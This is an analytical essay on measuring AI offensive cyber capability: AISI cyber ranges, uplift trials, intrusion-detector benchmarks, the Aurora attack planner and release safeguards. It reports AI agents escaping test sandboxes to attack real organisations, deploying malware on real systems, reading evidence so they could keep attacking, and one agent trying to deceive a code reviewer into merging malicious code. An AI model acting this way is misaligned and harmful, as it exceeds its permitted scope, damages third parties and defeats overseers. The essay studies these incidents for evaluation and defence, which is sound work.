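Counting only completions also hides how far the failed runs got. The first version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failures averaged about 18 steps ((10 × 22 − 3 × 32) ÷ 7), a little over halfway. But a step count doesn't show why a run stopped. AISI notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a model may lack the skill for one particular step or may be unable to keep a long operation going.

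More attempts would narrow the intervals only for the same network, as with Aurora's 250 runs. AISI has dozens of puzzles but only a few ranges, so it treats comparisons on the ranges as weaker evidence than comparisons on the puzzles.

### Adding defences

The Last Ones range has no defenders or defensive software, and models face no penalty for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. CAISI adds that the range contains an intentional attack path. A model that keeps searching the range is therefore looking for a path that certainly exists, whereas a real network may not have one.

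The missing alarms could make a large difference in a long attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 32 steps has a 5% chance of alerting someone who then ends the attack. The chance of completing all 32 steps unnoticed would be 0.95³² ≈ 19%. If detection is independent of everything else, a model that would finish 60% of its attempts on an unwatched network would finish only about 12% on a monitored one (0.60 × 0.95³²).

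Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in March 2026 that AI models' attacks tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). In June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reported that models tested on several simulated company networks could complete a fair share of realistic tasks and sometimes get past a machine's defences. But the study called them "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". They left warning signs, their results varied a lot from run to run, and they struggled with long sequences of steps after the first break-in.

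Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, later put 18 models on a defended company network. It scored them using the network's records, which is safer than relying on a model's account of what it did. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, four models took full control of the network, but only Claude Mythos could do so without starting with an employee's login.

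The ranking depended heavily on the software around each model. Without supporting software, Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, with 13 points against 80 for Mythos. When Booz Allen added a program that connects a model to security tools and keeps it on task, Sonnet 5 came close to Mythos. In the earlier comparisons on web challenges, a newer model had usually mattered more than a more elaborate design, so neither result is a safe general rule. Booz Allen published its ranking alongside a product for disrupting AI attacks, which gives it a commercial interest in showing that the threat is serious.

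The strongest laboratory evidence so far is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), which describes a new cyber range with stronger security controls and no planted attack route. The two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved the range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its twelfth (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026).

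For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the 95% interval starts at about 74% (0.025 to the power 1/12), and for 11 in 11 it starts at about 72%. Both lower limits are well above the 26% for the later Mythos Preview, and they come from a harder network. The small number of runs is therefore no longer the main source of uncertainty, at least for this network.

The conditions of the test are a bigger concern. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats:

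- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse.
- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- One standard group of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches issued since September.
- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.
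- The goal was narrow.
- A configuration mistake let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines.

The last of these weakens the result most, because getting in from outside is often a large part of a real attack. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the mistake cannot explain the successes by itself, since that model still failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took a median of 15.4 hours and cost a median of $168, so the five hours in Constantin's headline cannot be typical. For GPT-6 Astra, the medians were 42.6 hours and $429.

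Zero Energy resolves part of the question AISI left open in April. Models no longer need a planted route, and automated protection alone did not stop them. It does not show what would happen if trained staff noticed the attack in its third hour and began disconnecting machines. The NCSC, which had helped review the range's security design, still considered the result serious enough to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

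AISI staff also spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of AISI's cloud-based research platform, and they found and fixed several real problems. This is evidence that models can find faults in a network that nobody designed as an exercise. But finding a fault with the owner's help is much easier than using it to break in while the owner tries to prevent it.

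### Attacks that reached real organisations

In November 2025, Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* that attackers had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each attack.

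Outside experts disagreed about how independent the AI had been. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* cites some who thought Anthropic had played down the human role, and Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* describes similar doubts. CyberScoop, however, pointed out that researchers at New York University had already built a comparable system, which automated large parts of a ransomware attack. Full autonomy may not have been possible at the time, since Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes invented logins or presented public information as secret.

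Much of the dispute comes from the percentage, which measures the amount of work, not its difficulty. If a colleague unlocks the office door for Ana and she does everything else, she has completed four of the five steps, or 80% of the plan, but she would never have reached the parcel without him. In the espionage campaign, people chose the targets and built the software that directed Claude. The campaign is good evidence that AI can carry out a large part of a successful attack on a real organisation, but it does little to show that AI could have done so without those people.

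In the summer of 2026, several AI developers found that their models had reached real systems during tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations by basic means, such as weak passwords. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by then had not noticed anything.

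By September, Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, and had published a fuller assessment of the first three. The four incidents involved seven runs by four different models. In each case, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, malicious software that Claude Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 real systems.

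In July, Anthropic said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation in September, after experiments suggested that the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. Mythos 5 kept attacking even when researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A model's account of what it believes is therefore weak evidence, as its account of what it has achieved would be.

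AISI's *Incident Report* from August covers 122 runs of a security exercise by seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs faulty instructions made the exercise appear to have no permitted solution. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive the reviewer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of harm outside the test.

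These counts do not translate into success rates. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, so the other nine runs were among Mythos 5's 43 attempts, or 21% of them. But those attempts were not independent, because some agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 runs, nearly all of which gave the model no reason to approach an outside system. Dividing the number of incidents by that total would not measure how often an attack succeeds once a model attempts it.

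The outcomes depended on the target. The organisations in Anthropic's July report had weaknesses that took little skill to exploit, and nobody there was watching closely enough to notice. In AISI's case, an attentive person stopped the most serious attempt. The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence of technical ability, because OpenAI's models found and exploited a previously unknown flaw.

In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that nobody had yet observed a rise in real-world attacks comparable to that year's rise in software fixes. By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses. Counts of known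 attacks leave out failures that nobody noticed, so they cannot show how often AI-assisted attempts succeed.

### Why these cases do not validate planning from documentation

Anthropic and AISI describe ordinary AI agents in these incidents, and mention neither a library of actions labelled from tool documentation nor a classical planner. If such an agent breaks into a company, its success is evidence about the model and the software around it. It doesn't confirm that systems such as Aurora produce dangerous plans, because it doesn't show whether Aurora's labels are correct or whether its plans work on an unfamiliar network.

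The two approaches differ even more on Zero Energy. Zorz reports that the models formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools. They succeeded by working in a way that Aurora, which is limited to documented functions, is not designed to.

Success in the simpler incidents doesn't show that the attack plan was good either, because a weak password may remove the need for most of the steps that a planner would put in order.

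A direct test would run a planning system against several networks that its developers had never seen, with no description of the networks prepared in advance. The system's language model would also attack the same networks as an ordinary agent, with the same time and budget. Researchers would use the networks' own records to compare how many each had taken over. Nobody has published such a test of planning from documentation.

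### How much does a system help a person?

A system that can attack a network on its own may still add little to what some people can already do. Uplift is how much more a person can do with a system than with the tools and information already available. If a system can break into a certain network, it saves some time for an expert who could do so in a day, but it lets a beginner do something they could never have done without it.

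To measure uplift, researchers assign similar people at random to two groups, one with the system and one without, and give both the same unfamiliar tasks:

uplift = share who succeed with the system − share who succeed without it

Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a new tool may already be more skilled or more motivated. The tasks must be unfamiliar, or participants may succeed from memory. The group without the system should keep everything else, including search engines and ordinary software, or the measured benefit of the system will include help that people could have found elsewhere.

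Suppose 80 visitors each have to fetch a parcel from a building they have never entered. Half get a handbook, and half get the handbook and a planned route. If 24 of the 40 with only the handbook succeed, and 30 of the 40 with the route also succeed, the uplift is 75% − 60% = 15 percentage points. The margin of error is about 20 points either way, so the route might help a great deal or not at all. With 160 people in each group, the margin would fall to about 10 points.

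RAND, an American research organisation, ran a trial of this kind for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. It gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models and asked everyone to attempt three attack sequences, among other tasks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports mostly no statistically significant uplift in completing a whole sequence.

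On the easiest sequence, the completion rate was higher with AI access, by 18 percentage points among beginners and 5 among people with a technical background. An 18-point gap would matter if it were real, but the margin of error would be up to about 16 points in a comparison using all 157 people and about 22 using half of them. "No significant uplift" therefore means that the trial was too small to distinguish a moderate benefit from chance. The two harder sequences were even less informative because almost nobody completed them, with or without AI.

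Beginners who finished a task did so 2.2 times faster with AI, but this difference was also not significant. Because the comparison excludes people who did not finish, random assignment does not ensure that the two groups are alike. If AI helped some weaker participants who would otherwise have given up to finish slowly, the comparison would understate the benefit.

Safeguards reduced the help that participants received. Half of those with AI access had at least one request refused, and 40% of that group had to try again three or more times. The trial therefore measured the uplift from models as available to the public, while AISI's ranges measure what models can do with safeguards off.

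The models in the trial, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, are also much less capable than those that solved Zero Energy. AISI did not measure how much the newer models would help a human attacker. But when a model succeeds alone in every run, a beginner with unrestricted access would need to do little more than start it, so the uplift for a beginner on that network would be close to the model's own success rate. Measuring the uplift for an expert would require a trial.

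No published trial has measured the uplift from a system that plans from tool documentation. Aurora's user has to describe the target network in advance, so a fair trial would count the time each participant spends learning enough to write that description. It would also need a current comparison group. When Aurora's developers posted their first paper in July 2024, most people's alternative was to read the documentation themselves. By December 2026 many could give the same task to a general-purpose agent, so a trial would need to measure the uplift the planner adds to that agent.

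## What do defenders gain, and what does publication risk?

People who build intrusion detectors need recordings of attacks to test them on, and experts produce few. Choi and colleagues count 14 attack scenarios in MITRE's public series between 2019 and 2025, or one every 5.1 months. They compare this with the 3.3 minutes their own system needs to prepare a plan. The comparison exaggerates the time saved, because 5.1 months is the average gap between publications, not the work needed for one scenario. The 3.3 minutes also exclude the time people spend building and describing the test network. Still, no expert team working at close to MITRE's pace could produce the hundreds of attacks needed to test a detector thoroughly.

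Researchers therefore reuse old recordings. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026), which tests detectors in industrial conditions, reports that the most popular ones date from 2018 and 2020. They come from exercises organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, and the activity on the attacked machines was simple. *Building Next-Generation Datasets for Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that much of the normal activity in some of these recordings was scripted and repetitive. A detector can score well on such data by learning the script. The same paper reports that recordings of this kind often have gaps where logging failed or a machine was down.

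These detectors are provenance-based, meaning they turn a computer's logs into a graph that links each program to the files it opened, the programs it started and the connections it made. Most learn what normal activity looks like and raise an alarm when part of the graph looks unusual. In Ana's building, such a system would link each person to the doors they opened and the objects they picked up, so a guard could see that the visitor who borrowed a card at ten was the one who left with a parcel at noon.

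Researchers also need to know which parts of the graph belong to the attack in order to score a detector, and they disagree about this for the old recordings. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) compares two lists of attack items that different research teams use for the same DARPA recording, one with 12,852 entries and the other with 46. An article published by USENIX, a computing research association, concludes that detectors cannot be compared fairly because researchers label the data differently and divide it differently for training and testing.

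Generated attacks help with this problem because the plan lists every step. Cai and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Aurora's, took their labels directly from Aurora's plan files. They also propose a score that weights each step by its time, since an alarm at the start of an attack is worth more than one at the end. Suppose an attack has four evenly spaced events with weights of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. A detector that catches only the first two events scores (1 + 2/3) ÷ 2 ≈ 83%, and one that catches only the last two scores (1/3 + 0) ÷ 2 ≈ 17%. Both would have an ordinary detection rate of 50%. Cai and colleagues have not yet used the score in an experiment.

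### Aurora's test of three detectors

Wang, Li and colleagues used Aurora's 250 attacks to test three detectors, including NoDoze and FLASH. The detectors learned from five hours of simulated normal activity.

With 250 attacks, the 95% interval around a detection rate extends at most about six percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 250) ≈ 0.062). That is narrow enough to tell a good detector from a poor one, although the attacks share a library and a network and so are not fully independent. But a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags all activity will catch every attack. Adding attacks doesn't make the false-alarm rate more certain. That certainty depends on how much normal activity the detector was run on and how varied the activity was.

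Moon and colleagues work out how much the amount matters for one common type of detector. It gives every item in the graph a score for strangeness, finds the highest score in a sample of normal activity, and raises an alarm whenever a later item exceeds it. If the sample contains N items, and later normal items are drawn from the same population, the next normal item has a chance of 1 ÷ (N + 1) of being the strangest so far. Among M later normal items, the expected number of false alarms is therefore:

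false alarms ≈ M ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose a guard watches 100 ordinary visitors and then stops anyone stranger than the strangest of them. The guard will stop about ten of the next 1,000 ordinary visitors (1,000 ÷ 101). An equally good judge of strangeness who had first watched 1,000 visitors would stop about one. Moon and colleagues saw the same effect in a real detector. When they kept its scores fixed but set the threshold using only part of the day of normal activity, the median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

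The formula also assumes that later activity resembles the sample, but five hours is too short to cover nightly backups, weekly updates and the jobs that staff do once a month. If the sample contains no backups, the detector may flag the first one, even if it otherwise works well. Simulated users could make this problem worse or better, depending on whether the same simulation also produced the test activity. If it did, the test would contain little unfamiliar activity, and the false-alarm rate would look lower than it would be in an office.

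### Weak detectors or an unusual test?

In a smaller experiment, Cai and colleagues ran two of Aurora's attacks once each and tested eight detectors on the recordings. Human volunteers and an AI agent supplied the normal activity, such as browsing, editing documents and installing software. Only items directly involved in an attack counted as attack items, 20 in the first recording and 44 in the second.

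| Detector | First attack: items found (of 20) | False alarms | Second attack: items found (of 44) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThreaTrace | 20 | 88,235 | 44 | 13,202 |
| MAGIC | 20 | 24,843 | 42 | 2,074 |
| FLASH | 11 | 55,080 | 15 | 5,632 |
| NodLink | 1 | 9,219 | 13 | 1,306 |
| Orthrus | 0 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| Kairos, R-CAID and Velox (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these results would be much use to a security team. MAGIC found everything in the first attack, but an analyst checking its alarms in random order would look at more than 1,200 for each real one (24,863 ÷ 20). Three detectors raised no alarms at all. Cai and colleagues describe Orthrus as one of the few systems with compact and precise alarms, based on four correct alarms out of 11 in the second attack and none out of nine in the first. The 95% confidence interval for its precision in the second attack is about 11%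 to 69%.

The false alarms are a reason to doubt the test. Both recordings used the same machine configuration and normal activity, and differed only in the attack. But four of the detectors raised 7 to 12 times as many false alarms in the first recording as in the second. If those alarms had all come from normal activity, the counts should have been similar. The first attack may have caused many side effects that the strict labelling did not count as part of it, or retraining may have changed the detectors. Cai and colleagues do not explain the difference, but they say that some results may reflect their set-up, since they left every detector on its default settings and the training data may have covered too little normal behaviour.

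They also report that the detectors scored about as they had in earlier work on the DARPA recordings of attacks from 2018, where scores near zero were common under the same strict way of counting. This weakens the idea that Aurora's attacks are harder to detect because they are newer.

The high scores in the original papers often come from a more generous way of counting. ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on one DARPA recording, and only seven of them were on its developers' own list of attack items, a precision of 0.7%. But its usual scoring rule counts an attack item as found if there is an alarm within two links of it in the graph, and ignores false alarms that close to an attack item. One alarm can then count as finding hundreds of items. Moon and colleagues show that the same 994 alarms have a precision of 93.8% under this rule (12,847 ÷ 13,690). FLASH, one of the detectors in Aurora's test,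 uses the same rule, so its score could fall steeply between an old dataset and a new one if the researchers changed only how they counted.

Some of the older scores also depended on information that a user would not have. Moon and colleagues found that four published detectors used the test answers to set the model version or alarm threshold. In one set of experiments, removing that information lowered a summary score by 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the detectors' ranking did not change.

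A low score on generated attacks therefore shows that a detector failed in that test, but not why. To find out, researchers could put an old attack and a generated one into the same normal activity, train the same detectors for five hours and for several weeks, and count the results the same way each time. If scores fell only for the generated attack, the attack would be the likely cause. If they recovered with longer training, the problem would be the five-hour training time. Researchers would also have to check whether an alarm helps the person who receives it. Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, found that several detectors flagged an attack without providing enough context to investigate it.

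### Using plans to close routes

Defenders can benefit from attack planning without running an attack. *SPEAR* (Podder, Caglar and colleagues, 2025) converts a network's configuration and known vulnerabilities into PDDL. It then uses a planner to find possible attack paths and search for changes to the modeled network that would leave an attacker with no plan, or only a harder one.

The manager of Ana's building could use the same method to test changes. If reception stops lending cards to visitors, the planner finds no way for Ana to reach the parcel. If a clerk has to activate each card, Ana's plan still works but takes six steps instead of five. Bricking up the office door would stop Ana, but it would also keep out the people who work there. SPEAR's model includes the connections that the network needs for its ordinary work, so an administrator can see which of them a repair would break.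 Because the costs of repairs are hard to know beforehand, SPEAR offers several different sets of changes and lets the administrator choose.

SPEAR also drops the common assumption that attackers never lose what they have gained, which makes the model more realistic but the search harder. When conditions can only become true, a program can decide whether a plan exists in time that grows moderately with the size of the problem. When conditions can also become false, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known method solves every case quickly. Planners still solve many large cases quickly. Even so, as Hoffmann warns, finding no attack in the model does not prove that a network is safe.

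A program like this needs a description of what each attack step requires and changes, but not the commands to carry it out. Publishing it is therefore less risky than publishing a set of working scripts.

### The dispute over publication

On the Aurora project page, its developers offer a collection of generated attack plans, with details of the steps, and virtual machines to run them on. Their paper covers the ethics of this in three sentences, where they argue that Aurora gives attackers nothing they could not already get because it uses only known tools and public knowledge. Choi and colleagues' paper has no section on misuse, and Cai and colleagues discuss the limits of their dataset at length but not how an attacker might use it.

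The argument that this knowledge is already public is partly right. Anyone can get the tools, and security software already recognises some of what they do, as it did in Varunsegar's trials. An outsider would also have to obtain the description of the target that Aurora needs.

Public facts can be more useful collected than scattered, which is why people buy street maps even though anyone can walk the streets. If organising the documentation saves a defender months of expert work, it could also save an attacker some work, so the developers cannot easily claim that only defenders benefit.

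Relying on known tools may make Aurora safer to publish, but it also limits the benefit to defenders. The more Aurora relies on them, the less defenders can learn from its attacks about how a detector would handle an unfamiliar tool. The order of the steps is still new, which matters for detectors that connect events and may also matter to attackers for the same reason.

An uplift trial could settle much of this by comparing people who have only the public tool documentation, people who also have the released plans, and people who have a general-purpose AI agent instead of the plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing an exercise takes ten hours with documentation alone, six with the plans and two with an agent. The plans would save four hours for people without an agent but would add little for people with one. The concern would remain if the plans also made people with an agent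 faster.

The benefit also needs to be measured. A low score for an existing detector helps defenders only if somebody then improves the detector and the improved version catches more attacks that Aurora did not generate. If it doesn't, the developers may only have tuned it to recognise Aurora's attacks.

The benefits and risks may differ for each kind of material. Someone developing a detector mostly needs recordings and labels, which cannot be run against a network. A company testing its own alarms needs something it can run. Researchers could publish the recordings and share the scripts only on request, but that would make their work harder for other teams to check. Choi and colleagues could rerun ten of Aurora's plans only because the scripts were public.

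### Safeguards in late 2026

Developers of general-purpose AI models face a similar decision on a larger scale, and several have tied it to capability thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates a model "High" for cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating complete operations against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI uses automated tests for a first indication and deeper investigations, such as attempts by experts, to confirm it. A model rated "High" needs stronger safeguards before release.

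One such safeguard is to restrict who can use a model. In April 2026, Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that they could find and repair weaknesses before others had access to a similar model. This gives defenders time, but how much that helps depends on how quickly they make the repairs.

Developers train generally available models to refuse harmful requests, and they monitor how people use them. Monitoring led Anthropic to discover the espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025. Refusals also affect legitimate users, as they did in RAND's trial, because a tester's request can look just like an attacker's.

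Monitoring works only while the developer runs the model, so it is unsuitable for models that anyone can download. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%. Much of a model's skill at attacking seems to come from general skill at programming and problem-solving, which a developer cannot remove without spoiling the product.

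Governments also want to examine models before their public release. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement to give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the arrangement amounts to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Also in June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

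A test of written attack plans could contribute little to any of these decisions. OpenAI's threshold concerns operations that a model completes against protected targets, and a valid plan is not evidence that the model can complete one. A poor plan is not reassuring either, because an agent that plans badly in advance may still do well by trying one step at a time and reacting to the results. AISI's Zero Energy runs are much more direct evidence of whether a model can complete such operations.

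Written plans would be more useful for narrower purposes. A developer that has removed attack material from training could compare the old and new models' translations of the same tool documentation to see whether the removal affected specialist knowledge or only the test score. Written plans are also the right thing to test when deciding whether to publish a library or a collection of plans. Researchers would then need to know how many of the plans work on networks other than the one they were made for.
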